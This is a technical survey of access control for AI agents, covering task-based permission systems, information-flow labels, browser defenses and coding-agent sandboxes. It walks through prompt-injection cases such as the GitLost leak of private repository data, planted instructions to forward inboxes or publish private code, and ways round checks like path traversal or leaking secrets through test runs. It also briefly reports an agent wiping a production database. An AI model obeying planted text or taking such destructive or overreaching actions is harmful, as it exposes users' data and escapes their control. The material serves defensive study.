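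*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same order of events to a coding agent. The software fixes a limit on permissions for the whole task before any text from the repository is available, and sub-agents can only receive permissions within that limit.

#### Issue or withhold credentials

An agent using MiniScope starts with no permissions. MiniScope stores the user's real credentials and gives the agent only a session token. When the agent makes a permitted call, MiniScope attaches the real credential and forwards the call to the service. If MiniScope gave the agent the real credential, the agent could submit a harmless plan to get it and then use it for something else.

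The login fix needs no access to the deployment service or the production database, so the software would issue no credentials for either. The developer would still have to move any keys that the agent can find on the laptop.

#### Check each call

The agent now makes two requests:

```
edit_file(path="/work/shop/src/login.py")   allowed
read_file(path="/work/shop/.env")           denied
```

The third rule allows the edit. The second rule would allow the agent to read the settings file, which is inside the project folder, but Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules, so it blocks the read. It also blocks any call that matches no rule, such as a deployment. No model takes part in these decisions, so nothing the agent has read can influence them. By default, Progent explains the refusal to the agent, which can then try another approach.

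This policy has two weak points. A path such as `/work/shop/src/../.env` starts inside the permitted source folder but leads out of it, so the checker has to resolve the path before applying the rules. The file that the path leads to can also change between the check and the operation. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ZTAC that identifies the actual object before deciding, then checks again when the operation runs.

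The other weak point is `run_tests`, which runs code the agent has just edited. The agent could add a line to `login.py` that opens the settings file, and the test run would read the file without any call to `read_file`. Preventing this requires a sandbox or a settings file without production passwords.

#### Handle requests for more access

The test's error message mentions ticket 1182, and no rule covers the issue tracker. Progent handles this in two stages. A model first decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing the result of the agent's last call. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

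The proposal could be the work of an attacker, because the result may contain planted text. Progent therefore compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P′*. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that *P* allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only if:

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to search for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If the proposal restricts edits to the login code, the solver finds no such call and Progent applies the change. A proposal that adds a new permission, such as reading ticket 1182, needs approval even if it removes ten others.

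#### Revoke access at the end

MiniScope discards permissions granted during a session when the session ends, unless the user chose "Always allow". But a session can include several tasks, so if the developer moves on to a second bug in the same conversation, the agent keeps the access it received for the first. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each action correctly from maintaining least privilege throughout an agent's work.

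Users may also want to withdraw a permission earlier. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted. Most of the five commercial agents it examined allowed this.

### How four systems differ

Sharma and colleagues' own system, PAuth, moves the decision about what to allow to the services that receive an agent's calls. Suppose a user writes, "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". Chase receives the task and uses a language model to work out which call to expect, which is a payment to the user's Citi account for a quarter of the balance Citi reports. Citi signs the balance so that the agent can't change it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100. It would not accept $101, or $100 to anyone else, without asking the user.

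*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) audits an agent's tools in advance, then gives the agent only the tools it needs at each step.

| System | Who or what sets the policy | What it enforces | What users have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progent | A model, from the user's request, plus any standing rules that people write | Tools and their arguments | The request, the checking software and whoever approves extra access |
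| MiniScope | A solver, from the agent's plan, with the user's approval | OAuth scopes | Their own approvals and each service's description of its scopes |
| PAuth | A model at each service, from the user's request | The exact operation, including its arguments | Their own wording, the model's translation and each service's data |
| AgenTRIM | Software, using the audit | The tools available at each step | The audit and the selection of tools |

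Progent has the most detailed results against attacks. Shi and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defense and 1.0% with Progent, even with automatic approval of every request for more access. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and a careful human reviewer brought it to zero.

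Those tests used GPT-4o, an old model that was easy to attack. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that only persuade the agent to book a different, legitimate hotel. A policy that permits hotel bookings would let those through.

Zhu and colleagues found that OAuth scopes are hard to choose partly because they overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. Their MiniScope system uses a solver to look for scopes that cover every call in the agent's plan while allowing as few other operations as possible. Leading models from 2025, given the same task, chose the same permissions as the solver only 70–83% of the time. The solver also found six commercial connectors with excess permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50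 operations when its tools needed 32. The extra access included modifying and deleting email, although the interface described the connector as read-only.

A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. Two sets can each be just enough for the task even though neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses a cost model to choose between such sets, and that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the answer is unique. The choice can matter because one set might expose private messages and the other the company's calendar.

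MiniScope also starts from a plan the agent wrote. If a malicious email causes the agent to add a deletion to its plan, the smallest set of permissions the solver finds will include deletion. The user then has to notice that a request to reply to an email now involves deleting mail. Progent's first policy avoids this problem because the model that writes it hasn't read the email.

PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in its evaluation and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, which changed amounts, substituted tools or skipped conditions. However, Sharma and colleagues built the benchmark themselves and assumed that every task was unambiguous. PAuth would also be harder to adopt than Progent, which a company can put between its own agent and tools, because it needs Chase to interpret tasks and Citi to sign balances.

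### Noyan's evaluation of task-based permissions

Noyan's September 2026 evaluation measures how much access a task-based policy removes and how often it removes too much. The design and dataset come from an earlier paper, Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. An agent receives a permission only if it passes three layers:

1. A fixed limit for each department sets the most its agents can have.
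2. A classifier reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs.
3. Rules prohibit certain dangerous combinations, with exceptions for departments whose work requires them.

The dataset contains 600 written tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the minimum permissions it needs, out of a possible 15. Independent experts relabeled the tasks, and their labels closely matched the original ones. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

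The main classifier was RoBERTa-large, a small language model that a company can run on its own machines. Noyan compared it with a simple word-frequency method and with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples in its prompt. At their standard settings, the three made different errors:

| Classifier | Tasks with at least one unneeded permission | Tasks missing at least one needed permission |
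| --- | --- | --- |
| Word frequency | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large's errors for a security control, because an attacker can't use a permission the agent never received. A company that mainly wants its agents to finish their work might prefer Haiku's errors.

#### Security results and blocked tasks

To measure the access removed, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. All 15 permissions together score 31 points, and each layer's result is the share of those points it removes:

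| Permissions granted | Weighted access removed | Tasks missing a needed permission, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 15 for every task | 0% | 0 |
| Department limit only | 27.9% | 2 |
| RoBERTa-large only | 84.2% | 21 |
| Department limit and RoBERTa-large | 84.4% | 23 |
| All three layers | 84.4% | 23 |

The 84.4% score counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so an agent with no permissions at all would score 100%. Adding the department limit to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 points only because it removed permissions that two tasks required.

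The baseline is also unusually permissive, since few companies would give every agent all 15 permissions. The department limits are closer to normal practice, and the classifier still made a large reduction, removing 78.3% of the weighted access they allowed. Most of what was left was access the tasks needed, and Noyan's figures imply that even a perfect policy could remove only about 86% of the original total.

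The blocked tasks are a bigger problem. Before running the tests, Noyan decided that the system could be deployed only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a needed permission and average precision (the share of granted permissions that were correct) was at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. The strictest RoBERTa-large setting reached a precision of 0.941 but left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed. Replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list reduced the shortfall to 18%, still above the 10% limit. The full system's 23% shortfall is also uncertain because there were only 100 test tasks, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 16% to 32%.

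Noyan argues that better permissions would help more than a better classifier. Permission to read the database accounted for 25% of all unneeded grants. It covers both harmless and confidential tables, and a classifier can only grant or withhold it as a whole.

#### When the classifier fails

The rules on combinations never took effect while the RoBERTa-large classifier was working, so Noyan tested what would happen if an attacker bypassed it and the agent received everything its department allowed. In that test, the rules removed 11.5–13.6% of the weighted access in three departments and none in the other three.

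The rules also blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in the three affected departments. One rule removes web access from any agent that can read uploaded files. Every department's limit allows agents to read uploaded files, so data analysts' agents lost web access even for tasks that involved no uploads. Of the 57 tasks the rules blocked, 56 didn't use both capabilities in the prohibited combination. Noyan recommends blocking an agent only when it tries to use the second capability in a combination, but hasn't yet tested this.

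The evaluation has other gaps. Every task was synthetic and legitimate, so "attack surface" here means available access, not successful attacks. No agent carried out the tasks. The training and test sets covered the same six departments, and the classifier might do worse in a department missing from its training data. Noyan's results are good evidence that a task description contains enough information to remove most unneeded access, but they don't support letting the classifier block work automatically.

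### A budget for extra access

An agent that is denied a permission can still continue its work if it can get that permission for a few minutes. Parkinson and colleagues propose a system called elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can request others from a range that its owner has set. The organization also sets an overall limit, which rules out certain combinations entirely. For example, an agent that has read untrusted text and private data in one session might not be allowed to send anything outside the organization.

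Anything above the baseline comes with a time limit and draws on a budget. The cost per minute is:

```
s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + ...)
```

Here *w* is the weight of each permission, which is 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The multiplier *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. For a combination of three elements, *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of them and 3 when it has two. The system always refuses the third.

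Parkinson and colleagues apply this to their coding assistant's second task, fixing a failing build in a public repository. Anyone can write a public issue, so the session already includes untrusted text, and reading the code counts as 1.5 units per minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second element, so reading and writing together count as 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units per minute. This rises to about 14 if the agent asks for write access separately.

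An agent that reads for six minutes, reads and writes for six more, then returns both permissions uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the start uses 240. The agent can see these rates when it plans its work, and the plan that uses fewer units holds write access for six minutes instead of 20.

In the second part of the example, an attacker's planted instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories, one per minute, and the rate at which it uses its budget climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. It doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth, and it loses access to all eight when the budget runs out. The budget limits how much private code the agent can read and for how long, but only the ceiling prevents the leak, by refusing the agent's attempt to publish the code.

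These figures come from a short simulation with values that Parkinson and colleagues chose as an illustration. An agent may ignore the prices, but the ceiling and the budget still limit it. The controls can also hinder legitimate work. A developer who wants to move private code into a public repository would need a special exception, and an attacker could use up the budget so that the agent can't finish its real task.

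### Rules that users write

Users can also set permissions in advance by writing standing rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares this approach with two alternatives in a user study. One group of participants decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model to review each action, and the third wrote four rules that determined which actions would run, be blocked or need approval. All three groups supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent proposed 18 actions, seven of them beyond its assigned task.

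The model did well on this small, scripted test. It made the same decisions for every participant, allowing eight actions and referring ten to the user. Those ten included all seven actions that went too far, but also three of the 11 legitimate ones.

The model could see the assigned task, while the users' rules depended on an action's type of consequence, so two actions of the same type were treated the same even if the task called for only one of them. For instance, a rule requiring approval for all external email would interrupt an agent whose whole job was to email a customer. But planted text can't change the rule, and the user knows in advance what the rule will do.

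Software could also try to predict what a user would permit. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 people about hypothetical requests for their data and used the answers to design an early prediction model. Such predictions would save users effort, but a correct guess about someone's usual preferences doesn't mean they have agreed to a particular disclosure.

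### When the request doesn't show what the task needs

One objection to all of these methods is that nobody can know in advance which permissions a task will need. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The request shows only that the agent must find the email. The list turns out to require reading the user's recent messages and posting a summary on Slack. A policy that excluded those tools would make the task impossible, but one that allowed anything Alice might ask for would barely restrict the agent.

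Progent starts with a narrow policy and expands it as the agent learns more. But one of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The legitimate request for Slack access and the malicious request to send email both come from text the agent has read. The solver detects that each request would expand the policy, but it can't determine which one the user would want. Someone has to decide, and a person who approves everything gives up much of the protection. In the other benchmark Shi and colleagues used, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded when the test approved every expansion, mostly because the malicious tools closely resembled ones the task might need.

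Planted text can also get into the original request. A developer might paste a customer ticket into the prompt without noticing an instruction that an attacker hid in it. Deriving the policy before the agent reads anything else doesn't help then, because the attacker's text is already in the prompt. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much access if someone manipulates the task description. PAuth assumes that users carefully review every task before they submit it, but someone pasting in a long ticket may not.

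The best protection against a manipulated request is a limit that doesn't depend on the request. If the company has ruled out production access for all coding agents on laptops, a manipulated request can't grant it.

Each method has a cost in delay, blocked work or user effort:

- **Delay:** On tasks involving several applications, Zhu and colleagues' agent took 4.9 seconds without permission checks and 5.2 seconds with MiniScope. Having a language model choose the scopes instead raised the time to 20.5 seconds. None of these figures includes waiting for the user.
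- **Blocked work:** About a fifth of Noyan's tasks lacked something they needed. In practice, the agent would have to stop or ask for more access.
- **User effort:** In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, although that is a share of updates and not of tasks.

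Recurring jobs avoid much of the difficulty, because people can write the policy once and test it. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) takes this approach in its experiments. Human reviewers check the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the agent's model can neither write nor expand them. In one version, the service also refuses a request if the policy engine's answer is missing or malformed. A company whose agents repair failing tests every night could start with a policy like the one for `/work/shop` and check which calls it blocks. It could then add the permissions the repairs need and keep individual approval for unusual cases.

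## Controlling where data goes after an agent reads it

A policy can let an agent read a private file and post a comment on a public issue. Each permission may be sensible, but neither prevents the agent from copying the file into the comment.

### Two permissions that leak together

In July 2026, the security company Noma Labs described a data leak it called GitLost, which affected GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that runs an AI agent in response to events in a code repository. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow Noma attacked read newly assigned issues, replied with comments and could read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. Noma planted a request in a public issue, and the agent posted the contents of a private file in a public comment.

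In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. He was writing about an earlier attack, in which Invariant Labs got an agent to copy private repository data into a public pull request. The account's owner had only asked the agent to look at open issues.

According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma says code cannot fix the flaw and proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories. Noma has a point about the model, since a small change in wording got past GitHub's guardrails. But a workflow without access to private repositories could not have leaked them. If a workflow needs to both read private repositories and post public comments, software outside the model can block comments that contain private content.

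### Labels for secrecy and source

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, keeps them attached as software processes the data, and checks them before an action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data, and an integrity label, which records whether the data's source is trusted.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarize a private design document and a customer's ticket:

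| Data | Who may read it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design document | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Trusted |
| Customer ticket | Ben, Chloe, Dan | Untrusted |
| Summary of both | Ben, Chloe | Untrusted |

The summary could reveal something from either source, so only people allowed to read both sources may read it. It also counts as untrusted, because the customer could have influenced it. The software determines both from the labels of the inputs, regardless of what the summary contains.

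If *S* is the set of people who may read the data and *R* is the set who would receive it, the confidentiality rule allows a message only if:

```
R ⊆ S
```

The agent can send the summary to Ben but not to Ben and Dan, because Dan isn't allowed to read the design document. It also can't post the summary publicly.

This rule doesn't stop prompt injection, because an instruction in the ticket could still make the agent send Ben something misleading. A second rule therefore allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision or its details.

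### How FIDES separates planning from untrusted text

Under the second rule, an agent that reads the ticket directly cannot take any consequential action for the rest of the session. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, avoid this restriction by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. Zhou and Zhang explain that CaMeL runs its plan through an interpreter, which tracks where each value came from and checks policies at tool calls.

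Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft. Christodorescu and colleagues group it with CaMeL as a design that writes its plan as code, but FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop and chooses one tool call at a time. Suppose a user asks it to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack:

1. The planning model requests the emails, and the mail tool returns them with labels.
2. FIDES stores the untrusted text in memory and shows the planning model only a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0`.
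3. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarize that variable. FIDES stores the summary as another variable and gives it the emails' labels.
4. The planning model requests a Slack message to the colleague, with the second variable as its text.
5. FIDES replaces the variable with the summary and checks the labels before it sends the message. The action and recipient came from the user's request, so they are trusted, and the policy accepts untrusted text in the body.

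An instruction hidden in an email can't redirect the planning model, because that model never receives it. The instruction can still corrupt the summary, for example by making the second model return an empty one.

Some plans depend on what the emails contain. For example, a user may want a calendar event only if someone has requested a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no. The planning model then receives only one bit, which is too little to carry an attacker's instructions, so a policy may accept it. If the planning model needs the full text, it can open the variable, but FIDES then treats everything it decides afterwards as untrusted.

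Zhou and Zhang show that even a one-bit answer can be dangerous. For example, a yes to "Is this draft approved for external release?" could lead to confidential data being sent outside the company. A safe policy must therefore limit which questions an untrusted source can settle.

#### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and colleagues used for Progent. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, once the researchers had excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged. The checks provided the security, and the hidden variables helped the agent complete more work under them:

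| Tasks completed without an attack | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worst on travel tasks. The policies there let many tools run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so they didn't reduce the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed, while GPT-4o struggled to use FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. FIDES failed many banking tasks by design, because those tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

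The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use in its own data, and the policy check can't detect a wrong label.

### Browser agents

FIDES works best with tools that do one thing and return labeled data, and a web browser does neither. A click might open a link or delete an account, and one shopping page can contain the shop's prices, a stranger's review and the user's saved card.

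Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, extend the approach to browsers. Users list the websites they trust, and the operators of those sites label individual parts of each page. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public. It hides text in variables, as FIDES does, and applies a rule to each type of browser action:

| Action | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Reading a page | None |
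| Filling in a form without submitting it | Nothing untrusted influenced the action, or the site may receive the data |
| Clicking, submitting or navigating on a trusted site | Nothing untrusted influenced the action |
| Clicking, submitting or navigating on an untrusted site | Nothing untrusted influenced the action, or the site may receive the data |
| Running code in the browser | Always blocked |

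The rule for clicks is stricter on trusted sites because SPIDES assumes users have accounts only there. If an action fails its condition, SPIDES prompts the user.

Zverev and colleagues tested it on 28 simulated websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. In 50 of the attacks, once the planted instruction reached the main model, the researchers replaced the model's next actions with the attacker's, so the results depend little on how well a model resists injection. No attack succeeded with any of the five models. SOPGuard, a defense that asks for approval when data moves from one site to another, let through 53.2–73.2% of attacks.

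SPIDES completed 86.1% of the ordinary tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67.1% with Claude Opus 5.5. Without a defense, the rates were about 91% and 58%, based on the published figures. Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES partly because SPIDES hid credentials and phishing messages. When the model could see them, safety filters blocked some of its responses. The completion rates assume that the user approves every request in an ordinary task, with an average of 1.84 requests per completed task. SPIDES roughly doubled the cost of running the models, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

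One attack shows how the two kinds of label work together. A private message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard asked for no approval because the data stayed on one site, and the attack worked in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address but stopped the attack in all 25 runs by blocking the click on "Save changes", because untrusted text had influenced the agent. Its confidentiality label alone would not have stopped the attack, because it can't distinguish a private field from a public one on the same site.

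Without an attacker, that last check would pass. An overeager agent that decided to complete the user's profile could publish the address.

SPIDES also needs website operators to add and maintain the labels. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information many sites already provide. But the researchers labeled the simulated sites themselves, so their results don't show how accurately real operators would label their own sites.

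### Summaries and label creep

Labels that can only become stricter eventually restrict data that isn't sensitive. If an agent summarizes 40 public pages and one payroll file, the summary is labeled confidential even if it mentions nothing from the file. If the agent remembers what it read, its later work is labeled confidential too. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data has every label and tracking them is pointless.

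Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents to see whether better organization could stop sensitivity labels from spreading. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Labels spread less when agents passed data directly to each other than through a coordinator, because a coordinator picks up the label of everything it forwards. In a five-agent team with four sensitive calls among 20, a central coordinator raised the share by about five percentage points. Giving the sensitive calls to particular agents also helped, but labels still spread to other work even in the best arrangement.

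Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of label creep this way on an agent using Qwen3-8B, with a miss rate of 3.9%. A missing label can let a salary leak, which is much worse than an unnecessary label blocking a harmless summary. I would keep the strict rule for payroll and use estimates only where a leak would do little damage.

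Summaries can also omit who said what. If a summary reads "release approved", the agent may be unable to determine whether a manager or a customer wrote it. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each statement to its source and recording which decisions that source may influence.

### Releasing confidential data on purpose

An agent sometimes has to release confidential data, such as when a developer wants to publish release notes based on private code. Permitting such a release is called declassification. The equivalent for untrusted data is endorsement, which lets the agent treat the data as trusted for a particular purpose.

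SPIDES automatically allows an agent to type confidential data into any site's form if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, on the assumption that the user intended the release. This assumption is reasonable when the user has asked for exactly that release, but weaker when the agent is guessing what the user wants.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, a system that adds endorsement to FIDES. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Endorsement, combined with planning that takes the policies into account, reduced human interventions on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.9. But the user has to read the email carefully, because endorsing it also endorses any instruction hidden in it. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar blanket permission for releasing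 confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

*Agent libOS* (2026) makes each approval to release data valid once, for a specific sender, destination and text. An approval to publish one set of release notes would not cover an edited version. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a checker to help decide whether a release is safe. The checker sees the source records as well as the outgoing message, so it can catch a paraphrase that a filter reading only the message might miss. Neither method controls what recipients do with the data afterwards.

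### Controlling effects as well as calls

In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong argue that permissions should describe consequences. Permission to use a mail tool doesn't specify what the agent may send or to whom. They propose permitting a set of effects for each task, such as reading this quarter's receipts and disclosing a summary to Alice, the user's manager.

Each tool would need an effect contract, a signed description of everything a call could read, disclose or change. Before a call runs, software would check that the grant covers all its possible effects. If a receipt contains an instruction to copy Bob from finance on the summary, the agent may try to, but the software would refuse because the grant doesn't include disclosing the summary to Bob.

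A rule on the recipient's address, like those in Progent, would also block that message. Checking a call's effects matters more when its arguments don't reveal them. For example, an agent might send the receipts to an online analysis service through a call that looks like a calculation but discloses them to another company. A tool can also start forwarding data elsewhere without changing its name or arguments. An accurate contract would list both disclosures, so the software could refuse them.

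Wei and Xiong prove that no effect outside the grant can occur if every contract is complete and every effect passes a check. The first condition is harder to meet, and they acknowledge that an incomplete contract fails silently. They have not measured the system in use. They cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers in which about 40% offered tools without authentication. Services that don't check who is calling are unlikely to publish reliable contracts soon.

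Shells are harder still, because a contract for an arbitrary command would have to list almost everything the user's account can do. Effect contracts look more practical for services with a few well-defined operations, such as mail and payments. A coding agent would still need network restrictions to stop its commands from sending data in ways that bypass the label checks.

### Mistakes that labels allow

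Confidentiality labels control who learns something, but a deletion can cause harm without revealing anything. When Replit's agent wiped a production database, the harm was the loss of the data. Integrity labels help only if untrusted text influenced the decision. They may not help when a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and it deletes the wrong ones, because the request is trusted and the list of branches may be too.

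In a similar case from the FIDES tests, a user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The model treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. It had used only trusted data, so the policy allowed the change.

A company could apply the integrity rule to every file edit. That would catch cases where a ticket leads a coding agent to weaken a login check, but it would also require approval for every edit the agent makes after reading a customer's ticket.

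Labels can also miss information that an agent reveals through its choices. For example, an agent might read a confidential report and cancel a public event only if the report confirms a merger. The cancellation contains no text from the report, but an observer could infer the merger from it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean banning an agent from taking publicly visible actions after it reads anything secret.

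Wei and Xiong's proposal covers some of these mistakes by sorting effects by whether anyone can reverse them. An agent could have standing permission to read data and make reversible changes, but would need fresh human approval for payments, disclosures and other irreversible effects. Deleting a database that has no backup would therefore need approval, even if every label allowed it.

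## Sandboxes and permission rules in coding agents

Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, where one short command can start a program that opens hundreds of files and contacts several servers. Agent makers limit such activity with permission rules, which determine whether the agent's software submits an action, and sandboxes, which restrict what the resulting process can do while it runs.

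In the login example, a rule let the agent run the tests, but the tests ran code that the agent had just edited, and that code could have opened the settings file. The command would look the same whether or not the code did so. A sandbox can block access to the file no matter which program tries to open it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) criticizes defenses that judge an agent by its prompt and tool calls, because they miss a malicious script if the command that starts it looks harmless.

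A sandbox lacks other information, as Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, point out:

| Action | What a permission rule can check | What a sandbox can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a file | The path in the request | Whether the file it leads to is writable |
| Sending data | The name of the service and the message | The network destination |
| Running a shell command | The text of the command | The files and connections the command uses |

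A permission rule can block a message for containing a password, but a sandbox usually can't, because it controls only where the message may go.

### File, process and network boundaries

A file boundary sets which files a process may read and which it may change, and the two sets can differ a lot. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a white paper from the security company NCC Group, reproduces the sandbox profile that Claude Code generated for one project on a Mac. Commands could write only to the project folder and a few places for logs and temporary files, and they could not change the agent's own settings. But the profile allowed them to read files anywhere on the machine, including any login key stored outside the project.

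Because commands can read so much, the network restrictions have to keep keys from leaving the laptop. Under the same profile, a command could connect only to two ports on the laptop itself, so any outside traffic had to pass through another program. Many products allow connections to a list of approved hosts. Plaskett found that Cursor's default list included sites such as GitHub, where anyone can publish, so an attacker could use an approved site both to deliver instructions and to collect data.

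A process boundary sets which programs a command may start and which running programs it may contact. The restrictions have to apply to every program the command starts, or the agent could get around them by launching another program. Contact with running programs also matters because a program already running outside the sandbox may have much wider access.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

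A sandbox doesn't limit what a process does on a service if the process can read a token and reach the service that accepts it. A credential broker keeps the token outside the sandbox and attaches it only to requests that a policy permits, as MiniScope does. The agent never receives the token, so it can't copy it, and it loses access as soon as the broker stops accepting its requests.

The agent can still ask the broker to do something harmful, though, and the broker is a way out of the sandbox. Singh and Srinivasa tested a similar arrangement, in which a program outside the sandbox sends approved messages for the agent. They ran 18 attack tasks and 12 ordinary ones, each twice per configuration, with one open-weight model. The sandbox blocked all outside connections, and half of the ordinary tasks involved an upload:

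| Configuration | Harmful runs, out of 36 attacks | Ordinary runs completed, out of 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No controls | 12 | 24 |
| Permission check only | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 | 12 |
| Both, with an outside program sending messages | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a search for secrets | 2 | 24 |

The outside program restored every upload, but it also delivered secrets in four runs because it checked a message's destination, not its contents. The search for secrets looked for complete lines from sensitive files. In one task, the agent sent only the secret value, without the rest of its line, and the message went through both times.

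A stricter version accepted only a fixed public message. In a small follow-up, it blocked both attacks but also both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written a line break in a different form. After Singh and Srinivasa made the check tolerate such differences, both uploads succeeded and both attacks still failed. Two runs of each kind show only that the method can work. Someone must also know in advance what the agent should send, so the method suits status reports better than code reviews.

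### NCC Group's comparison of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex

Plaskett's paper compares the controls that vendors ship in agents that people run on their own machines, as of May 2026. Plaskett examined documentation, configuration and, where available, source code, and classified vulnerabilities that vendors had already fixed. The paper focuses on attacks that run an attacker's code, treats data theft as secondary, and excludes MCP servers and plugins. It does not measure how often attacks succeed, so it can't rank the products by safety.

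The defaults differed considerably:

| Product | Sandbox by default | What the agent may do without asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code in the terminal | Off | Read |
| Cursor's desktop editor on macOS | On | Read, write and run commands in the project, and contact approved hosts |
| Codex in the terminal | On | Depends on a separate approval setting |

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) is the source for the Codex default, which Plaskett does not state. Plaskett notes that network controls were changing as the products developed, so a company should check its own version before relying on these settings.

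Claude Code checks its permission rules in the order "deny", "ask", "allow". Its sandbox, when a user turns it on, covers shell commands and the programs they start. The tools for reading and editing files depend on the permission rules instead. Codex has one setting for what the agent can technically do and another for when it has to ask. Cursor's desktop editor and terminal agent are separate products, each with its own configuration.

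Sandboxing also depends on the operating system. On a Mac, all three products build their sandboxes on Seatbelt, a mechanism built into macOS. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap. Codex has its own sandbox for Windows, but Claude Code had none there unless the user ran it inside WSL2, which provides a Linux system within Windows. Two developers could therefore use the same agent with the same permission rules, and only one would have a sandbox.

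#### Intended behavior and vulnerabilities

Plaskett wanted to find out which attacks vendors consider their responsibility. Broadly, the user is responsible for the environment the agent runs in, while the vendor is responsible for protecting files outside the project and making the sandbox and network controls work.

When someone starts Claude Code or Cursor's terminal agent in a new project folder, it asks whether they trust the folder. If a repository can run code before the user answers, that is a vulnerability. Claude Code had one on Windows before version 2.1.90, when it could run a program from a cloned repository before asking. If the user trusts the folder and its settings files then run a malicious script, vendors treat that as the user's risk. Cursor's desktop editor did not ask by default, so opening a folder was enough to trust it.

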